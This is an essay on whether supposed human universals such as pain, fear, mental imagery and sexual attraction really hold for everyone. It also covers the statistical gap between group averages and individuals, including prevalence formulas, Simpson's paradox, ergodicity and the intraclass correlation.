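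In 2014, Ernest Mas-Herrero and his colleagues described healthy students who got little or no pleasure from music. These students could tell sad music from happy music, and their bodies responded normally to winning money, but their heart rate and skin conductance barely reacted to music that others found moving. Later brain scans suggested weak communication between the areas that process sound and those that process reward, so both systems seem to work but to be poorly connected. The usual estimate is that 3 to 5 per cent of people have this condition, called specific musical anhedonia. The estimate comes from questionnaires, so it depends on the score at which researchers count weak enjoyment as none.

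In 1880 Francis Galton published replies from people he had asked to picture their breakfast table and report how bright, sharp and colourful the image was. To his surprise, many of the scientists he asked first said they had no such images and had taken "the mind's eye" for a figure of speech. A modern reanalysis by William Brewer and Marlene Schommer-Aikins concluded that Galton had exaggerated how common this was among scientists, but some people do lack mental images. When Carla Dance and her colleagues (2022) gave about a thousand people a standard questionnaire, 0.8 per cent reported no visual imagery, and 3.9 per cent reported either none or only dim and vague images.

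The evidence no longer comes only from self-reports. Most people's pupils narrow slightly when they imagine something bright, and Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such narrowing in a group who reported having no imagery. Yet many people who cannot call up an image when awake say they dream in pictures. They seem able to produce images, but not at will, which makes their condition harder to class as a missing capacity than an inability to feel pain.

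Anthony Bogaert (2004) analysed a survey of more than 18,000 British adults, in which about 1 per cent said they had never felt sexually attracted to anyone. In a later British survey the figure was about 0.4 per cent. In a small laboratory study, Lori Brotto and Morag Yule found that asexual women's bodies responded to erotic films much as other women's did, so at least some asexual people evidently have the capacity for arousal. They lack attraction to particular people, but a survey answer cannot show whether they lack the capacity for attraction or have never encountered whatever would bring it out.

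**Concern for others.** Psychopathy is a combination of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and impulsive or antisocial behaviour. A 2021 meta-analysis of about 11,500 adults by Ana Sanz-García and colleagues put its prevalence at 4.5 per cent across all instruments, but 1.2 per cent in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised. In that test, a trained assessor scores each person on twenty items. Since everyone falls somewhere on such a scale, the prevalence depends on the cut-off as well as the instrument.

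*What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists ways that people with psychopathy resemble people with amygdala damage. They startle less when threatened, sweat less when expecting something unpleasant, and are worse at recognising fear in faces and voices, all of which suggest a weakened capacity. Harma Meffert and her colleagues found that inclination may matter too when they scanned psychopathic offenders watching films of hands being hurt or caressed. The offenders' brain responses were well below normal, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. These men seem at least partly able to share other people's feelings but not inclined to, and the inclination matters more to anyone who depends on their goodwill.

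### What "normal" could mean

The easiest way to avoid the circularity is to call a person normal with respect to a trait if most people are the same. But then "all normal people have it" is true of every trait that most people have, including right-handedness. The claim is no longer empty, because someone has to count people to check it, but it now means something like "most people have it." One could instead require people to be typical in every *other* respect. A physicist without mental images might well qualify as normal by that test, and would then be a counterexample to the claim that all normal people have them.

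In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse defines the normal function of a body part biologically, as its statistically typical contribution to survival and reproduction among people of the same sex and age group. A disease is an internal state that reduces some functional ability below its typical efficiency. It need not make anyone feel ill, so colour blindness counts. The parts can also be psychological, as *Is infertility a disease and does it matter?* points out, so the definition can cover mental universals.

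Defining "normal" by the traits that typically help people survive or reproduce works well for pain, which usually keeps people alive by warning them of injury. But it also turns "all normal people have this trait" into a claim that is true by definition, because anyone who lacks such a trait counts as abnormal. Whether the trait is typical and useful is still a question of fact, but answering it doesn't establish how many people lack the trait.

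People who lack mental imagery seem to survive and raise children perfectly well. Unless someone finds that the lack impairs survival or reproduction, they are healthy by Boorse's standard and so refute the claim that all normal people have mental images. Boorse does allow for variety within a species' design, noting that it is typical of humans to have blood of type A, B, AB or O. One could similarly say that humans typically either have mental images or do not, but then having them would no longer be the universal trait.

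Elselijn Kingma criticised the comparison groups on which Boorse's definition depends. She argues in *What is it to be healthy?* (Kingma, 2007) that if heavy drinkers formed their own group, their damaged livers would be typical of it and would therefore count as healthy. Boorse wants groups based on sex and age (and, in some contexts, race) and not on drinking, but he cannot justify this by saying that heavy drinkers are diseased, since disease is what he is trying to define. Saying that his groups are natural or uniform doesn't help either, because people with Down's syndrome, like men, share a genetic cause and a recognisable set of features.

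Kingma's test case is homosexuality, which Boorse classed as a disease because it interferes with reproduction, while insisting that this did not make it bad or in need of treatment. She imagines a rival theory identical to his except that it also groups people by sexual orientation. On that theory homosexuality is healthy, and she finds no fact about the world that favours one theory over the other. The same argument would apply to asexuality. Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his groups are the ones relevant to health, and that other groups would define some other concept. She is willing to accept this, but then the choice of groups already settles whether homosexuality is a disease, and the theory gives no independent reason for the classification.

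*Health as a Secondary Property* endorses her objection and asks why we shouldn't group people by postcode or make of car. *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture* argues that medical practice does not always follow Boorse's groups. Doctors diagnose osteoporosis by comparing a patient's bones with those of young adults, so an eighty-year-old whose bones are typical for her age can still have the disease.

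A third option is to call people normal if they developed as humans do when nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* traces this idea to Aristotle. It fits S.M. well, since she remembered being afraid as a child, before the disease had destroyed the tissue. It fits a child with two faulty copies of SCN9A less well, because nothing outside the child interferes, and we can call the mutation itself an interference only if we have already decided what form the child should have taken. We can't use evolutionary biology to decide that because, as Hull argued, variation is normal in a species. The philosopher Andrew Lavin proposes instead that a feature is normal if being human explains why a person has it, however common or rare it is. This avoids counting how many people have the feature, but it requires an explanation for each trait, and researchers lack one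 for most of the traits on Brown's list.

The table applies the three tests to the six cases. A "yes" is a reason to set the person aside as not normal.

| Case | Is it rare? | Does it hinder survival or reproduction? | Did something disrupt development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | Yes | Yes | Only if a mutation counts |
| No fear of outside threats | Yes | Probably | Yes, a disease |
| No pleasure in music | Depends on the cut-off | No known effect | Nothing known |
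| No mental images | Yes | No known effect | Nothing known in lifelong cases |
| No sexual attraction | Yes | Yes, reproduction | Nothing known |
| Psychopathy | Depends on the cut-off | Disputed | Disputed |

It is better to drop the word "normal" and identify the exceptions by some feature other than the missing trait. The claim "Everyone feels pain except people with faults in NTRK1 or SCN9A, or with damaged nerves" could be proved false, and it was. Researchers have since found patients whose insensitivity comes from faults in two other genes, NGF and PRDM12, so the list of exceptions visibly had to grow.

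### Why nobody notices

People can only name exceptions they know about, and someone can lack a common experience for years without realising it. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander collected examples in *What Universal Human Experiences Are You Missing Without Realizing It?* (2014), on his blog Slate Star Codex. One is from a writer born without a sense of smell, who only discovered this at fourteen. She had told her mother that dinner smelled great, held her nose over Brussels sprouts and bent down to sniff roses. Then a school assignment required her to describe the Garden of Eden using all five senses. She could say that a peach smelled good and garbage smelled bad, but not how else their smells differed.

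She had learned from other people when to say that something smelled good, which was enough for ordinary conversation, and she assumed that their experience was like hers. Alexander made the same assumption about sex. He took a long time to realise that he was asexual because he supposed that everyone found sex unappealing until they had enough practice. Similarly, Galton's scientists thought that nobody had mental images, while the people who did have them thought that everybody did.

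Psychologists have found a milder form of this in ordinary judgements. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross and his colleagues asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused estimated that most other students would make the same choice they had.

A missing sense may cause too little trouble for people to notice it. Scientific American's *What would you do if you had no sense of smell?* reports that people born without smell have much the same quality of life as others. Kartik Chandra, who was born without it, describes the lack mainly as an annoyance in his essay *Scent Sentence Sentience* (Chandra, 2026). He can eat raw garlic without a qualm, but all juices are just sweet liquids to him and expensive meals are largely wasted on him.

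If an ethnographer had asked the girl's mother whether everyone in the family could smell, the mother would have said yes, and the girl would have agreed. So the absence of reported exceptions to the universals on Brown's list is weak evidence that there are none, especially for private experiences. Behaviour is easier to check, but the girl's behaviour would have misled an observer for fourteen years.

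The stories also make it easy to see missing capacities everywhere. Alexander wonders whether his indifference to jazz is like being unable to smell perfume. It might be, but plenty of people dislike jazz and love other music. Slate Star Codex's *Concept-Shaped Holes Can Be Impossible To Notice* also responds to a reader who guessed that other people could not reach him emotionally. Alexander feels that he has genuine emotional connections, but he remembers that Galton's subjects had not noticed anything missing either. Introspection cannot settle the question, but something like the peach assignment might, because it called for distinctions that only a person with the experience could make.

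### How many people have everything

Most people can lack at least one common trait even if few people lack any particular one. If 300 traits are each present in 99 per cent of people and occur independently of one another, only 4.9 per cent of people (0.99³⁰⁰) have all 300. This is the same calculation as for the genes behind a complex adaptation. The figure of 300 is only illustrative, since many entries on Brown's list describe societies rather than individual people.

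Real traits are not independent. A fault in the gene SCN9A removes both the ability to feel pain and the sense of smell, and a person with psychopathy tends to lack guilt, fear and sympathy together. When exceptions cluster in the same people, more people have every universal trait than if the traits were independent.

| How the exceptions fall | Share of people with all 300 traits |
|---|---|
| Spread as evenly as possible | 0% |
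| Independently | 4.9% |
| In 60 independent bundles of 5 traits | 55% |
| In 30 independent bundles of 10 traits | 74% |
| All on the same 1% of people | 99% |

In every row, people lack three traits on average. Correlation changes only how the missing traits are spread across people. In the top row everyone lacks exactly three, while in the bottom row one person in a hundred lacks all 300 and everyone else lacks none.

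Nobody has measured these correlations across Brown's list, so the true figure is unknown, but we can set limits for a few traits. Suppose that 4 per cent of people get no pleasure from music, 0.8 per cent have no mental images, 1 per cent feel no sexual attraction and 1.2 per cent have psychopathy. Then between 4 and 7 per cent of people belong to at least one of these groups, depending on how much the groups overlap.

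Boorse noticed the same thing about frogs. A textbook describes *the* frog, but there may be no individual frog that matches it in every respect, because each is unusual in some way or has been injured or sick.

### When exceptions do not matter

He did not think this was a fault in the textbook. The function of the lens in the human eye is to focus light on the retina, and that is still true even though some people have cataracts. The philosopher Michael Thompson makes a similar point about sentences such as "the domestic cat has four legs". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that these sentences describe a form of life and can be true even if the feature is rare.

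This reply works for many purposes. A biologist explaining why pain evolved can ignore the very few people who do not feel it, and so can someone comparing humans with other species. The reply also works for researchers tracing how pain signals reach the brain, who learned from patients with SCN9A faults how much depends on one sodium channel. A doctor can also rely on a generalisation about a species when exceptions are rare enough, as Boorse notes of the pancreas. She does not check that each patient has a pancreas before she considers pancreatitis.

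But the doctor is relying on the frequency, which Thompson's kind of sentence does not give. If "humans care about one another" could be true even though most humans did not, it gives us no reason to expect a stranger to care about us. To rely on a stranger's concern, we need to know how many people lack it and what happens if we guess wrong. A lender who trusts everyone because 99 per cent of people are honest may make money on a thousand small loans and lose everything on one large one.

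The reply also cannot support a claim about what every person experiences or wants. One per cent of humanity is more than 80 million people, and they are still counterexamples to such a claim even if a description of the species can leave them out. For example, hospital staff normally plan pain relief after surgery on the assumption that the patient will be in pain, but *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* is about a patient for whom they could not assume this.

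## Why a result about a group may fail for its members

How far we can rely on a claim about people depends on how many of them it fits, but psychologists seldom report that number. They usually compare average scores or calculate correlations across people. Readers can easily mistake an average for a statement about most people, or a correlation across people for a description of what happens inside each of them.

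### When an average describes most people

Suppose a psychologist asks people to rate how good it is to help a stranger and how good it is to help a cousin. The difference between a person's two ratings is the effect for that person. Let *m* be the average effect and *s* the standard deviation, which measures how widely people spread around the average. If the effects follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), then

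share of people with a positive effect = Φ(*m*/*s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above its middle. A person has a negative effect only by falling more than *m* below the average, and the larger *m* is relative to *s*, the fewer people do.

| *m*/*s* | Share with a positive effect |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.3 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 84% |
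| 2 | 98% |

Statistical significance is a weak indicator of this share. A result is significant if chance alone would rarely produce it, and a large enough sample can make almost any average difference significant. With 1,000 participants, a ratio of 0.1 would easily pass the usual test, even though 46 per cent of people would have the opposite effect.

Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, made up scores for 50 people who take a test twice. They made four versions of the data, each with a highly significant average gain of 57 points but a different spread of gains. Everyone improved in the version with the least spread, but six people got worse in the version with the most. The gains in that version had a standard deviation of 48, so the formula predicts that 88 per cent of people would improve, and 44 of the 50 did.

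If effects follow a bell curve, a positive average means that more than half of people have a positive effect, so an average universal is also a majority universal. But real effects may not follow a bell curve. A few people may have very large effects, like the four in ten who outweighed the other six in the earlier example, or many people may have no effect. The formula therefore gives only a first estimate, and researchers still have to look at the individual scores.

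### Measurement noise

Individual scores contain errors. People misread a question, get distracted or let the slider slip. Random errors cancel out in the average, but they make people look more different from one another than they are. If *e* is the standard deviation of the error in each person's measured effect, the share who appear to have a positive effect is

Φ(*m*/√(*s*² + *e*²))

which is closer to 50 per cent than the true share. In the extreme case, everyone has exactly the same positive effect, so the true share is 100 per cent. If the error is a little over three times as large as the effect, only 62 per cent of people will appear to have it. A raw count of 62 per cent could therefore mean that 62 per cent of people have the effect, or all of them, or any share in between.

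Researchers can correct for this if they measure each person's effect more than once. They can then work out the reliability, ρ, which is the fraction of the variance (the square of the standard deviation) that comes from lasting differences between people. Dividing the measured ratio by √ρ gives the true ratio. For example, a measured ratio of 0.5 suggests that 69 per cent of people have the effect. If the reliability is 0.25, the true ratio is 0.5/√0.25 = 1, and 84 per cent of people have the effect.

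Another remedy is to pull each person's noisy estimate towards the average. The Association for Psychological Science's *When One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that Paul von Hippel and Brendan Schuetze recommend this for extreme estimates, because estimated effects vary even when the true effect is the same for everyone. The adjustment improves the estimate for each person, but it distorts the count of people with a positive effect in the other direction. The adjusted estimates vary less than the true effects do, so in the example just given, 98 per cent of them would be positive instead of 84.

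### How many people fit a published pattern

In *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions* (2023), McManus, Young and Sweetman surveyed 588 laypeople and 244 researchers recruited through a society of social psychologists. Everyone read the results of an experiment on moral judgement, followed by a typical summary of the form "People judged …". Half saw a simple comparison and half saw a more complicated result. Respondents then said what percentage of the experiment's participants they thought the word "people" referred to.

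Most respondents thought the claim meant that more than half of participants fit it. Among laypeople, 81 per cent thought so for the simple result and 88 per cent for the complicated one, compared with 73 and 80 per cent of researchers. Even larger majorities, from 80 to 93 per cent, thought that more than half of participants *had* to fit the claim for it to support a general theory of how individual minds work. Professors answered much as students did. Seventeen researchers pointed out in a comment box that you cannot tell from an average difference what percentage of participants fit the claim.

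McManus and colleagues then reanalysed the data behind ten recent publications, five on moral judgement and five on other social judgements. They counted a participant as a match if that person's answers showed every difference the published claim described, in the same direction, even if only by a single point. The share of participants who matched ranged from 3 to 50 per cent.

| Published claim about people's judgements | Participants who matched it |
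|---|---|
| Helping a distant person seems less acceptable the closer the helper is to whoever goes without | 3% and 8% in two experiments |
| A beard makes anger both quicker and easier to recognise | 13% (45% for speed, 25% for accuracy) |
| The size of an offence matters more for harm than for impurity | 22% to 46% in three experiments |
| Anger and silence both look guiltier than a calm reply to an accusation | 38% |
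| Jokes about a group are most acceptable from its own members | 45% |
| Black people face more hardship than white people, especially among men | 50% |

The researchers went looking for cases like these, so the table does not show how common the problem is. Most of the claims also have several parts, and few people match a pattern with many parts for the same reason that few have every common trait. The claim with the lowest score requires four ratings to fall in one particular order. Four different ratings can fall in 24 orders, so someone answering at random would match about 4 per cent of the time. Even the averages did not fit that claim, because they lacked some of the differences it required.

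One of the ten publications was McManus and Young's own. They had found that people think better of someone who helps a stranger than of someone who helps a cousin, presumably because nobody is obliged to help a stranger. But when the helper has to choose between the two, people think better of the one who helps the cousin. Both preferences appeared clearly in the averages. McManus and Young acknowledge that they had meant the claim to apply to most people, but only about 30 per cent of participants showed both preferences.

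This is because only about 51 per cent of participants preferred the stranger's helper when there was no choice to make, and only 55 per cent preferred the cousin's helper when there was. If the two preferences were unrelated, 28 per cent of people would have both (0.51 × 0.55), which is close to what happened. The standard test for such a reversal checks only whether the gap between the two ratings shifts in the predicted direction on average. The gap shifted that way for more than 60 per cent of participants, but it did not change sign for about half of those participants.

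McManus and colleagues accept that the predicted pattern was still the most common, and so the best guess about how a new person would answer. The next most frequent pattern fitted only about 13 per cent of people. But they argue that psychologists looking for general laws of the mind want more than the most popular of thirteen possible patterns. The way people were counted also makes the predicted pattern look slightly more dominant than it was, because everyone who reversed their preference falls into a single category, while those who preferred the stranger's helper both times are divided among three, according to which preference was stronger.

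Average ratings can show a pattern that no individual's ratings show. Suppose half the participants rate three acts 1, 3 and 2, and the other half rate them 2, 1 and 3. The averages are 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which rise steadily, but no participant's ratings do. McManus and colleagues built artificial data sets of 100 people in which every group-level test succeeded but not one person showed the full pattern, though they know of no real data set like that.

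Noise might explain the low figures, so the researchers ran four more experiments on strangers and cousins, each with more than 1,200 people. Each experiment removed one possible source of error for half the participants.

| Change to the method | Match without the change | Match with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with the rating scale, and feedback on how others use it | 24% | 27% |
| Seeing all the scenarios before rating any | 24% | 19% |
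| Scenarios identical except for the detail under study | 24% | 17% |
| Permission to opt out of the scale | 22% | 23% |

None of the changes helped significantly, and two made the match significantly worse, which is good reason to doubt that clumsy methods caused the whole problem. But the experiments could not remove ordinary random error, and the authors acknowledge that it could have made their shares much too low or too high. When each person gives only one rating per situation, researchers cannot tell a slip of the slider from a real difference of opinion. The reanalysis shows that the published averages were poor evidence about most people, but it does not establish what most people think.

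### Individual differences cannot rescue a missing effect

Researchers who accept that people respond differently may be tempted to use those differences to explain any failed experiment. In 1996, John Bargh and his colleagues reported that people walked more slowly after seeing words associated with old age. In 2012, a team led by Stéphane Doyen could not reproduce the result in its first experiment, which used a larger sample and automatic timing. Aytürk and Saribay suggested in 2026 that individual differences might hide such effects. The word "elderly" could remind one person of a frail grandparent and another of a vigorous retiree, so that their opposite responses cancel out.

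The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack answered them in Replication Index's *Individual Differences Do Not Salvage The Priming Train Wreck* (2026). He agrees that such differences are possible and worth studying. But they can only explain variation in a real effect, and cannot show that an unreliable effect is real. A 2006 experiment seemed to find that the words slowed people who liked the elderly and sped up people who did not. That analysis had only about 67 participants, and the experiment found no significant effect overall. A study too small to detect an effect is usually even worse at detecting how the effect varies between people.

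Claims that an effect depends on circumstances or differs between groups of people have often failed to replicate. The Association for Psychological Science cites four large replication projects in which about half of simple effects held up, but only one in five of the effects that depended on a further condition did. In medicine, one review found 117 claims that a treatment worked differently in some subgroup of patients. Researchers had tried to replicate only five of them, and all five attempts failed.

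### From a correlation across people to one person

Ellen Hamaker, a methodologist at Utrecht University, uses typing to show how a correlation can mislead. Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have practiced more. But anyone who tries to type faster than usual makes more mistakes. The numbers below are invented.

| Typist | Typing slowly | Typing fast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
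| Anna | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 40 words a minute, 10 errors | 35 words a minute, 9 errors |
| Ben | 50 words a minute, 5 errors | 60 words a minute, 7 errors | 55 words a minute, 6 errors |
| Carla | 70 words a minute, 2 errors | 80 words a minute, 4 errors | 75 words a minute, 3 errors |

Across the typists' averages, every extra 20 words a minute goes with three fewer errors. But when any one typist speeds up by 10 words a minute, they make two more errors. If Anna saw only the comparison between typists and sped up to improve her accuracy, she would make more errors.

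This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole group disappears or reverses within its parts. Here the parts are people, but they can also be countries or hospitals. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of drawing a conclusion about individuals from a relationship that holds only between groups or averages.

The paradox follows from how joint variation adds up. Statisticians measure it with the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one falls as the other rises. For measurements of several people on several occasions,

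total covariance = covariance of people's averages + average covariance within people

In the table, the covariance of the averages is −40 and the covariance within each typist is +5, so the total is −35. A survey that measures each person once can estimate only the total. The same −35 could come from typists who all make fewer errors when they speed up, or from typists whose errors are unrelated to their speed.

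The inference from the group to each person would be safe if typing were ergodic, meaning that variation across people matched variation within one person over time. The psychologist Peter Molenaar brought this idea into his field from physics. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, break it down into two requirements. The process must be stationary, meaning that its averages, spreads and correlations do not change over time. It must also be homogeneous, meaning that these are the same for every person. Learning violates stationarity, since a student who masters calculus stops being frustrated by it, and almost any lasting difference between people violates homogeneity.

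Ergodicity can fail even when everyone follows the same rule, because homogeneity also requires people to have the same averages. Hamaker and Schuurman imagine a researcher whose diary study shows that a drink reduces anxiety by the same amount in every participant. He then surveys a large sample on a single evening and finds that people who drank more are more anxious. The relationship looks reversed because the survey mostly picks up differences between people in how much they usually drink and how anxious they usually are.

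Ergodicity is so strict a condition that hardly any psychological process could meet it, but researchers can sometimes draw conclusions about individuals from group data without it. Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, argue that researchers can often remove the differences that prevent such an inference. If we subtract each typist's average from the scores in the table, all three show the same relationship between speed and errors. In real data, researchers may not know which differences to remove, and they may have to remove so many that the result is no longer very informative.

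### What happens when researchers follow individuals

Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, compared the two kinds of correlation in the same data. They used six existing studies from the United States and the Netherlands in which people had reported their feelings, or had their heartbeat recorded, dozens or hundreds of times. They calculated a correlation over time for each person and a correlation across participants for each occasion, treating each occasion as a separate survey.

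In one of the studies, 78 people, more than half of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, rated their feelings four times a day for a month. People who worried more than others also tended to be more depressed, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). Within a single person over time, the correlation averaged only 0.40 and ranged from −0.11 to 0.89, so some people did not feel more depressed when they worried more.

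Over all six studies, the average correlation within people agreed with the correlation across people in four of nine comparisons. Agreement was best for the relationship between positive and negative feelings. In every comparison, the correlations of individuals were two to four times as spread out as those of the surveys. Each survey pooled dozens of people, mostly the same ones every time, so its correlation was bound to be steadier than any one person's. The difference in spread is therefore not a measure of how much people differ.

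The prevalence formula gives a better idea of how many people the result for worry holds for. The individual correlations had a standard deviation of 0.22. With about 130 reports from each person, chance would produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 even if everyone had the same true correlation, so most of the variation seems to be real. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.21, and the share of people with a positive correlation is Φ(0.40/0.21), or 97 per cent. For fear and avoidance, where the average within people was 0.23, a similar calculation gives about 86 per cent. In these data, the direction of the relationship probably holds for a large majority, but its strength varies so much that the group average is a poor guide to how strong it is in any one person.

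Therapists treat phobias with exposure, which means getting people to approach what they fear, on the assumption that avoidance maintains fear. Fisher and colleagues point out that a patient whose fear and avoidance are unrelated might need a different treatment. This possibility is worth investigating, but the correlations do not show that exposure fails for such people.

A more radical example comes from personality research. The standard model describes people on five dimensions, such as extraversion and conscientiousness, because questionnaire answers form five clusters when researchers compare many people. Molenaar and Cynthia Campbell instead analysed the answers that single individuals gave over many occasions. Lundh (2023) recounts in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* that they found two clusters in some people and three or four in others,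 and that the questions that clustered together also differed between people. The five dimensions may still be a good way to describe how people differ from one another, but they do not appear to describe how each person varies from day to day.

Lundh also draws on the psychologist John Richters to warn that a correlation across a group may have different causes in different members. Suppose marital conflict and antisocial behaviour have a correlation of 0.34 across a sample. Conflict may cause the behaviour, the behaviour may cause the conflict, or something else may cause both. Each explanation may be right for a different set of families, although researchers usually assume that only one is right and try to find out which. In some families, the behaviour might even reduce conflict by uniting the parents against it.

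Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026) have since found reversals in how brain activity relates to stopping speed, in a much larger study, *Nonergodicity and Simpson’s paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*. They scanned the brains of about 4,400 children during a self-control task. The children pressed a button to show which way an arrow pointed, but had to hold back whenever a stop signal appeared. Children who could stop faster tended to have more activity in several frontal and parietal regions. Within a child, though, activity in such regions was higher on the trials where stopping was slow. A researcher who saw only the comparison between children might have concluded that extra activity there makes a child stop faster.

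Even the result within children did not hold for all of them. The team split the children by whether their expectation of a stop signal rose or fell as the run of trials without one grew longer. In half of the brain networks examined, the relationship between activity and stopping time had opposite signs in the two groups. The associations were generally small, and the team estimated the stopping time on each trial with a mathematical model because nobody can observe it directly. Reaction times, which the team did observe, also showed reversals in several brain areas.

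A study of how much people care about being moral gives an example of Simpson's paradox in which the parts are countries. Mariola Paruzel-Czachura and Cillian McHugh analysed answers from 46,490 adults in 67 countries for *Who Cares more about having moral traits?* (2026). Participants rated how much it mattered to them to be, for example, caring, fair and honest, and to have others see them that way. Petrova (2026) reports in *Women globally place higher importance on moral identity than men* that older people scored slightly lower when the researchers treated the whole world as one group, but slightly higher within countries.

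Both results can be true if the countries with older participants tended to have lower scores. Someone who knew only the worldwide figure would guess wrongly about how a typical 70-year-old compares with younger neighbours. But the within-country figure doesn't show that people care more about morality as they age, because each person answered only once. The older participants grew up in a different time and may have cared just as much at twenty.

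### A pattern that also holds within people

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz holds that values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as kindness and fairness to everyone, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values, such as equality and personal power, conflict. Much of the evidence came from correlations across people. If people who value power more than average tend to value equality less than average, the two are placed far apart. But Schwartz explains the circle by conflicts that each person faces, which correlations across people cannot establish.

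In 2017 Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested whether the circle also exists within individuals. They used five samples, including a representative one from Britain, a general one from the United States, and students in Britain and Iran. Their method, called unfolding, places people and values as points on the same map. The more important a value is to a person, the closer the two points lie. If the circle exists within individuals, a person whose point is near power should be far from equality, with the other values at distances in between. The method doesn't force the values into a circle, but they formed one in all five samples, in largely the order Schwartz had predicted, and the map represented most individuals well.

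A map that fits each person's own ranking is stronger evidence than a correlation, because it implies that the circle also holds across people, while the reverse is not true. *Age and Personal Values*, by Borg, Hertel and Hermann, reports a similar result for different ages from two representative surveys. The order of values around the circle largely stayed the same, both across and within individuals, while people's priorities shifted.

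The inference may work here because the circle describes which values go together, not which ones a person prefers. Two people at opposite edges of the map disagree about almost everything, yet both fit the circle. The researchers did find some people who fitted poorly, so the evidence supports a pattern that holds for most people in the populations they sampled. They also looked at how people rank their values at only one time. Finding out whether someone who becomes more ambitious also comes to care less about equality would require following people over time.

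### Designs that can test a claim about persons

Many experiments test different groups under different conditions, so they cannot measure how many individuals show an effect. McManus and colleagues cite a 1999 demonstration in which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was. Those who saw 9 gave it a higher average rating than others gave 221, presumably because they were thinking of small numbers, but nobody who saw both would say that 9 was larger.

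The problem remains even when no one disputes the measure. Suppose that 60 per cent of patients recover with a drug and 50 per cent with a placebo. If researchers assigned patients to the two groups at random, they can conclude that the drug raises the chance of recovery by ten percentage points on average. But it might help 10 per cent of patients and harm none, or help 50 per cent and prevent recovery in 40 per cent. The results fit both possibilities and everything between them, because no patient took both the drug and the placebo.

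Researchers should test each person in every condition where they can, and report how many people show the effect, which Speelman and McGann call its pervasiveness. This count is simple and works on existing data, but if each person gives only one answer per condition, it cannot separate real effects from noise. Asking people to compare two things directly, such as which of two faces looks angrier, should reduce the accidental differences that come from rating them separately.

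Repeating each condition many times is better still. Researchers can then test for the effect within each person, as they would normally test a whole group, and estimate its prevalence, the share of the population who have it. Some people will test positive by accident and others will have the effect but test negative. If α is the chance of a false positive and β the chance that the test detects a real effect, then

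prevalence = (share who test positive − α)/(β − α)

Suppose 30 of 50 people test positive, the false positive rate (α) is 5 per cent, and the test detects a real effect 80 per cent of the time (β). The prevalence of the effect is then (0.60 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), or 73 per cent. If the test never missed a real effect, the prevalence would be 58 per cent. The number of trials matters because it determines how often the test misses a real effect.

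McManus and colleagues recommend testing claims that most people have an effect against the "majority null hypothesis", that half of the population or fewer have it. In a sample of 50, with the same rate of false positives, rejecting this hypothesis at the usual 5 per cent level would require at least 33 people to test positive. The standard null hypothesis, that nobody has the effect, is far easier to reject, but rejecting it supports only the claim that some people have the effect.

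Another approach is to fit one statistical model to everyone's repeated answers. The social psychologist Niall Bolger and his colleagues recommend linear mixed models, which estimate both the average effect and how much the effect varies between people. These are the *m* and *s* of the prevalence formula, with the noise already removed. Calculating the share from them still requires assuming a bell curve.

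No sample of people can prove that everyone has an effect, just as no sample of societies can prove that all of them have a trait. Even if 300 randomly chosen people all had the effect, up to about 1 per cent of the population might still lack it. To support a universal claim about individuals, researchers would need random samples of this size from many societies, a test accurate enough to recognise exceptions, and a clear statement in advance of whom the claim leaves out.

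To test a claim about a process, such as worry lowering mood, researchers have to observe each person many times and analyse each person's series separately before combining the results. Hamaker and Schuurman argue that this is how to look for a general law, if a law must apply to every case. Uher, Arnulf and colleagues (2025), in *Psychology's Questionable Research Fundamentals (QRFs)*, likewise want psychologists to generalise case by case instead of from samples to individuals. Comparing the first and second halves of a series helps show whether the process is changing. A correlation over time can still mislead about causes, since a bad night's sleep may produce both worry and low mood. To find out whether one thing affects another in a given person, researchers would have to change the first at randomly chosen times and see whether the second changes.

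These designs don't work for studying lasting changes. A child who has learned to read cannot go back to being illiterate for comparison, and nobody can grow up twice in different families. Researchers can still compare groups and estimate average effects, but the share of people who benefited may remain unknown however large the study is.

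## How much people differ within societies and between them

How well an average describes one person depends on how widely people are spread around it. International surveys suggest that, on most questions about values, two people from the same country differ almost as much as two people from different countries. People often assume instead that most of the spread in values lies between nations. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites a Canadian survey in which three quarters of Ontarians felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own.

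### The intraclass correlation

Researchers compare the two kinds of spread with the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between groups / total variance

The total variance is the variance between groups plus the variance within them. The ICC is 0 if all groups have the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group gives the same answer.

Suppose people in two countries of equal population rate the importance of tradition from 0 to 10. In the first country, half answer 1 and half answer 7, so the average is 4. In the second, half answer 3 and half answer 9, so the average is 6. Each country's average is one point from the overall average of 5, so the variance between countries is 1² = 1. Each person is three points from their own country's average, so the variance within countries is 3² = 9. The ICC is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10.

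If you don't know a stranger's country, the best guess at their answer is 5. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is then √10, or 3.16 points. If you know the country, you can guess 4 or 6 accordingly, and you will always be wrong by 3 points. Knowing the country therefore reduces the error by 5 per cent. In general, it reduces the error by a fraction of 1 − √(1 − ICC).

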